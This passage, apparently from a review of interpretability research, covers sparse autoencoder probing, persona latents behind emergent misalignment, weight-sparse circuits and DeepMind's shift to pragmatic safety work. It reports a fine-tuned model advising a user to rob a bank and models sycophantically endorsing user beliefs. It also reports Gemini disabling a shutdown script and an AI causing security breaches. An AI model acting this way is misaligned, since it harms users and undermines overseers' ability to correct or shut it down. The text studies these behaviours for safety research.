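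SAE probes also often generalised worse than logistic regression on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data. One task was to spot the phrase "living room". The most relevant latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French, and it did not activate on the French phrase at all. A person reading its top examples would probably have labelled it "living rooms", but it mainly tracked the English words.

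Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in October 2024, on a biology-related task. They had taken each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had so far read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic approach on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the standard probe in that comparison was still reading only the last token. They gave it access to the whole prompt as well, with this score:

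$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_u e^{x_u\cdot q}}$$

Here x_t is the activation at token t. The probe learns a direction q, which sets each token's weight a_t, and a direction v, which measures the property in question. Once this probe was among the options, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%, at most five of the 60 datasets, so most of the apparent advantage had come from using more tokens.

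Kantamneni and Engels (2025) had wanted SAEs to outperform other methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that results repeatedly looked good for SAEs until they built a stronger baseline, and then the advantage disappeared.

They also compared eight SAE designs on the smaller Gemma 2 2B, including the original ReLU design, Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. Probes built on newer designs performed slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. In 2024 the two labs had competed to improve reconstruction, but those improvements brought little or no measurable benefit on this task.

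### Finding errors in datasets

SAEs were most useful for finding problems in the data. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a well-known collection of English sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Many of the sentences where the latent conflicted with the label did look ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict contradicted the original label for 25% of them. On those sentences, the latent matched the majority verdict much more often than a logistic regression probe trained on the original labels did. Across all the sentences, the latent and the probe were about equally accurate.

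In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, a latent that responded mostly to full stops separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI-written passages more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

Ordinary probes could expose both problems. A logistic regression probe also picked out mislabelled CoLA sentences, and the probe for AI-written text responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text. Kantamneni and Engels still found the work considerably easier with SAEs, because the public website Neuronpedia already had descriptions of the latents. They also thought the probe method might miss a spurious cue if it was only the second or third most important, whereas an SAE lists several candidates separately. SAEs may therefore save researchers time here, even if a determined researcher could find the same things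 without them.

### What DeepMind decided

Smith and colleagues wrote that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning work to understand and improve SAEs themselves, but would keep SAEs as one of their tools. They no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in them, though they did not think SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them.

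The DeepMind team called its own probing results disheartening, but not enough to justify the change alone. Besides the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, the team cited Farrell and colleagues, who found SAEs worse than simpler unlearning methods at removing bioweapon knowledge from a model, and negative results on steering from Wu and colleagues. The successes measured against proper baselines mostly involved narrow or contrived tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a kind of search pattern used in programming. SAEs also had known faults, including latents that missed many examples of the concept they seemed to represent. The team argued that if SAEs were a big advance, good uses for them should not be so hard to find.

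The team said it might return to SAE research if it found an especially promising direction or if others made progress on the main problems. It advised anyone continuing the work to focus less on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on why SAEs fail at practical tasks. It saw Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example, because a small change to the training loss had greatly reduced some known faults.

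### Whether a perfect SAE would have passed

In an exchange on X, Nanda said the early hopes for SAEs were that they would find concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent concepts crisply, and ideally break activations down completely. He thought the probing experiment tested the hopes for crispness and completeness. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disagreed. He expected that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly into understandable parts might not give sparse probes that generalised much better than dense ones. He argued that the experiment really tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. If they do not, in his view, that is a limitation of interpretability in general, in a setting where he saw little reason to expect it to help.

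Kantamneni and colleagues had made a similar concession in their paper, and a commenter on their *Takeaways* post explained how it could happen. Some properties may combine many basic concepts. If a property depended a little on each of 200 concepts, a perfect SAE would have a clean latent for every one, but a probe limited to 16 latents would miss most of them, while a dense probe could combine them all. The commenter also objected to the use of layer 20 for every task. The researchers had chosen it because it suited the standard probes best on average, but the model might represent a given concept more simply at another layer.

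Marks's argument is a good reason not to treat the k-sparse scores as a direct measure of SAE quality. But it does not explain why the probe's score fell by 0.048 when it was given the SAE's reconstruction. An SAE that missed nothing would reproduce the activation exactly, so the score would not fall.

Nanda replied that the case also rested on other failed applications and faults in SAEs themselves, and that members of his team disagreed about how much weight the probing experiment deserved. But he said that if the argument for SAEs was that they were useful, they should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been content with a score slightly below the linear probe's. To him, a large gap meant that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent was not a real concept in the model or because the SAE was poor. The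 persuasiveness of this argument depends partly on which of the team's two descriptions of the k-sparse gap one accepts.

Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that was supposed to identify people's professions from short biographies but had learned to rely on gender. They removed the latents related to gender, without data that separated gender from profession. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words had since turned out to work well too, which made the task less impressive. He still thought the approach could matter where nobody can collect data to separate two explanations, such as whether a model is giving the answer it believes or the one it thinks the user believes.

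In the comments under DeepMind's post, one of Nanda's colleagues described SAEs as just another unsupervised method, like clustering, and no longer expected them to reveal the directions a model truly uses. The colleague thought SAEs can give a quick first impression of a model or dataset but often divide things up in unhelpful ways, and that a supervised method will probably work better once a researcher knows what to look for. The colleague was also unsure whether SAEs are better at suggesting hypotheses than methods that don't need access to a model's internals. Marks mostly agreed and said he had always treated SAEs as a kind of clustering loosely tied to the model's mechanisms. He granted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's computation probably had a lot to reconsider.

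## Case studies and circuit experiments: what each lab did next

After DeepMind moved away from SAEs, OpenAI kept using them, mostly to find out why a model was misbehaving. Its main case was emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow thing badly makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues had discovered this when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

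### Persona latents in GPT-4o

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects, as fine-tuning on insecure code does. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, car maintenance and other subjects. After the car-maintenance training, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

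To find the cause, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on a middle layer of GPT-4o and compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions on 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and kept the 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen most.
2. They steered the original model with the decoder direction of each of these latents. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment. Subtracting the same directions made the fine-tuned models behave better.
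3. They read the texts on which those ten latents were most active.

The latent with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on role-play jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the other latents responded to sarcasm. They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during its original training. Because a villain would give bad car advice, fine-tuning on such advice can lower the loss by strengthening the model's imitation of a villain, which also brings out a villain's other habits.

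The toxic persona latent also gave early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. Suppressing the misalignment did not require an SAE; about 120 examples of secure code were enough.

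Wang and colleagues write that SAEs got them to an answer faster than simpler ways of finding directions in a model's activations. This is a judgement about their own working speed, and a simpler method might have found the same directions. They also acknowledge that the case was easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could trigger it at will, and had two versions of the model separated only by a short round of training. As a partial check, they ranked the latents again using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, but someone who did not know what to test for would have had to pick them out by reading.

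Researchers outside OpenAI have since found much the same thing in open-weight models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used SAEs on four such models. By steering with single latents, they made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. In *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI examined the latents whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. Several of them represented a helpful assistant, and steering showed that they contributed to good behaviour.

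### Choosing latents by their effect

The latents that change most during fine-tuning need not be the ones that cause the bad behaviour, and often there is no "before" model to compare with. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore estimated each latent's effect within a single model. Ideally they would remove one latent at a time and see how much less likely the bad answer became, but with 2 million latents that would take 2 million runs. Attribution approximates all of them from one gradient calculation:

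$$\delta_i = -(g\cdot d_i)\,\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here a is the activation at a token, ā is the average activation over many prompts, d_i is the latent's decoder direction, and g is the gradient of the loss on the answer, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in a. If moving along d_i lowers the loss by 0.2 per unit, and the activation lies 3 units further along d_i than average, then δ is 0.6. Resetting the activation's component along d_i to its average would raise the loss by about 0.6 and make the answer less likely. The estimate is poor if the gradient changes much over those 3 units.

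Dupre la Tour and Mossing calculated the difference in δ between a bad and a good answer to the same prompt, then averaged it over pairs of answers. They used 35 pairs for a model with emergent misalignment and 148 for a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. The same latent ranked first in both models. It was most active on heated political writing, and steering towards it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%.

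In both cases, more latents that could change the behaviour were among the 100 with the highest attribution than among the 100 whose activations differed most between models. This comparison, and another with random latents, show that attribution is a good way to choose among an SAE's latents. Neither compares the SAE with a method that doesn't use one, such as steering with the average difference between the activations for good and bad answers. OpenAI's case studies and DeepMind's probing test therefore don't contradict each other. OpenAI used latents to suggest causes, which it then checked by steering, and an SAE can be useful for that even if its latents are too incomplete to make a good classifier.

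### Training a model with few connections

OpenAI's other line of work used no separate dictionary. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which nearly all the weights, the numbers that connect one part of the network to another, are zero. A neuron with only a few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many places or take part in many unrelated jobs. This method changes how the model computes, whereas an SAE describes the activations of a finished model.

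The models are small transformers trained on Python code. After each training update, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, keeping half the weights in a row of 0.9, −0.05, −0.4 and 0.02 would leave 0.9, 0, −0.4 and 0. Training starts with all the weights in use and gradually keeps fewer, until only about 1 in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. Zeroed weights still receive gradients, so a weight can return if an update makes it large enough.

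Gao and colleagues next looked for the circuit behind each of 20 tasks they had written. In each task, the model must choose between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. They gave every node (a neuron, or a channel through which a layer reads or writes) an on/off switch, and trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. Because the switches are step functions, training them requires a substitute gradient much like the one in JumpReLU SAEs. A node that is off is fixed at its average value on ordinary text. The target loss was 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

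This procedure tests whether the circuit is sufficient, because the model has to do the task with everything else switched off. Gao and colleagues then switched off only the circuit. Performance collapsed, so the circuit was also necessary. At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted text equally well.

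The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes joined by 9 edges (nonzero weights), and works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive on any opening quotation mark. A second is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

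The four main components of this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that a person might one day trace such circuits without choosing a task first. They are less hopeful about a second circuit, which determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two, because its six channels have 283 edges.

The bracket circuit allowed a stricter test. It estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. If this is right, the model should misjudge the depth of long lists, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. The full model did fail on long nested lists, closing them with one bracket instead of two, and similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. Correctly predicting an unknown error in the full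 model is much stronger evidence for the explanation than fitting the examples used to find it.

The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and worked out each by hand in about a day. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread across several nodes. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues struggled to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

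The researchers propose getting around this by training a sparse model as a translation of an existing dense one. At each step of the network, a "bridge" converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training runs mixtures of the two models, switching from one to the other partway through, and penalises any difference from the dense model's output. Each bridge is in effect an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's own activations. When the researchers changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model from double to single and sent the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second edit, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, so this demonstrates the idea only at a very small scale.

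### Whether the circuits are faithful

A 2026 replication from Anthropic's fellowship programme found reasons to doubt that the pruned circuits are faithful, meaning that they do the task in the same way as the full model. It used simple English stories instead of Python, and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits and that the circuits look readable. It then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the "right" next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No sensible model would have a circuit for this, but pruning found one that was over 95% accurate with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

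Another experiment used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". Every example used for pruning paired a man's name with a woman's, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite gender to the second. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it cannot have relied on the second rule, yet pruning often produced a circuit that used only that rule. Some nodes also changed their meaning after pruning, including one that separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the original model.

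Gao and colleagues' necessity test does not rule this out, because it shows that the full model needs those nodes but not that it uses them as the circuit does. They had written that their tests were imperfect and that full confidence would require a stricter method. The replication also set deleted nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI had replaced them with averages. This made the circuits smaller and, the replication's author later suspected, perhaps less faithful. The author blamed the pruning method and drew no conclusion about weight-sparse training. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger than for the others, because its prediction held for the full model.

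*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, avoids the problem by not pruning. A language model writes a short description of when a single weight matters across all kinds of training text, and the researchers check the description on new text. By this measure, 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models were interpretable, compared with 5–9% in two dense ones. This supports OpenAI's claim that sparse training makes models more readable, though most weights in the sparse models remained unexplained.

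### DeepMind's pragmatic programme

Nanda's team at DeepMind set out its new direction in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely, and would start from problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. For each problem, it looks for a proxy task that it can measure now and on which progress should carry over to the real goal. It tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and turns to more complex ones only if those fail.

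The team had already taken this approach to a report that Gemini sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's reasoning, without using SAEs or circuit analysis, and found that the model seemed mainly to be trying to finish its task. When they made the instructions say clearly that shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

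That same month, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on weight-sparse models, defended the older goal of full understanding. He argued that researchers were still finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that it was too early to give up.

DeepMind's pragmatic approach has produced probes that detect misuse of Gemini. In January 2026 the company reported that it had put them into use, and described how it had tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. This can happen with the weighted average that Kantamneni and colleagues used in their stronger baseline, because harmless tokens dilute the weight of a suspicious one. If a suspicious token scores 5 and every other token scores 0, the suspicious one gets 43% of the weight in a 200-token prompt but only 0.7% in a 20,000-token prompt. DeepMind's new designs avoid this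 dilution by relying on the highest-scoring tokens. Probes cost almost nothing to run because they use activations the model has already computed, and the team found that it could save money by sending only the uncertain cases to a second language model.

Anthropic also turned towards near-term safety uses of interpretability, in December 2026.

### Gemma Scope 2

In the same month as its pragmatic manifesto, DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and related tools for every size of its Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team had only stopped prioritising research on improving SAEs, so the release was largely consistent with that decision. Few outside groups could afford to train so many. The inclusion of larger models and chat versions also let outsiders study behaviour that is barely present in small models, such as refusals and jailbreaks.

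The new SAEs are designed to correct two known faults. The first is that JumpReLU tends to produce latents that are active very often. The usual L0 penalty doesn't specifically discourage these, because one latent active on 20% of tokens adds as much to the penalty as twenty latents each active on 1%. A frequency penalty further penalizes latents that are active too often.

The second fault is that a general latent can have unexplained gaps. Imagine an SAE with a latent for animals and another for dogs. When the text mentions a dog, the cheapest solution is to switch on only the dog latent and let its direction include whatever dogs have in common with other animals. The animal latent then stays silent on dogs, and anyone who relies on it to detect animals will miss them. Matryoshka training discourages this by making the first part of the dictionary work alone:

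$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|^2$$

Here x̂₁:ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents only, and the sum runs over several values of m, up to the full width. If the animal latent is among the first thousand and the dog latent is not, the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct dogs without the dog latent, so the animal latent must switch on for dogs as well.

### Goodfire and the return to neurons

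By late 2026, OpenAI was looking outside the company for help with interpretability. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had held several talks with Goodfire, an interpretability startup that Anthropic backs. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches that summer. Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable if it did not sell, according to the report as relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

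On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire would be one of four outside organisations to work inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will monitor and debug training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, though he welcomed the extra help.

According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* rejects the main reason for building SAEs, which was that single neurons are too muddled to interpret. The essay argues that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition in vision models, including some Cammarata had helped publish.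 In the old vision model with the famous cat-and-car neuron, almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary improvements to its architecture, and judged 99–100% of the new last-layer neurons easy to interpret.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, counting a neuron's strong positive and strong negative values separately. The estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and depends heavily on what counts as one job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata regards this as one job that has spread to related things, but a stricter reader might count two. Cammarata Calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against taking the number as precise.

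In a companion study with more exact tests, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model was 95% accurate at using the description to distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text. This test is easy because random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, which undid 73% of the damage caused by removing the neuron. The descriptions work best for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.
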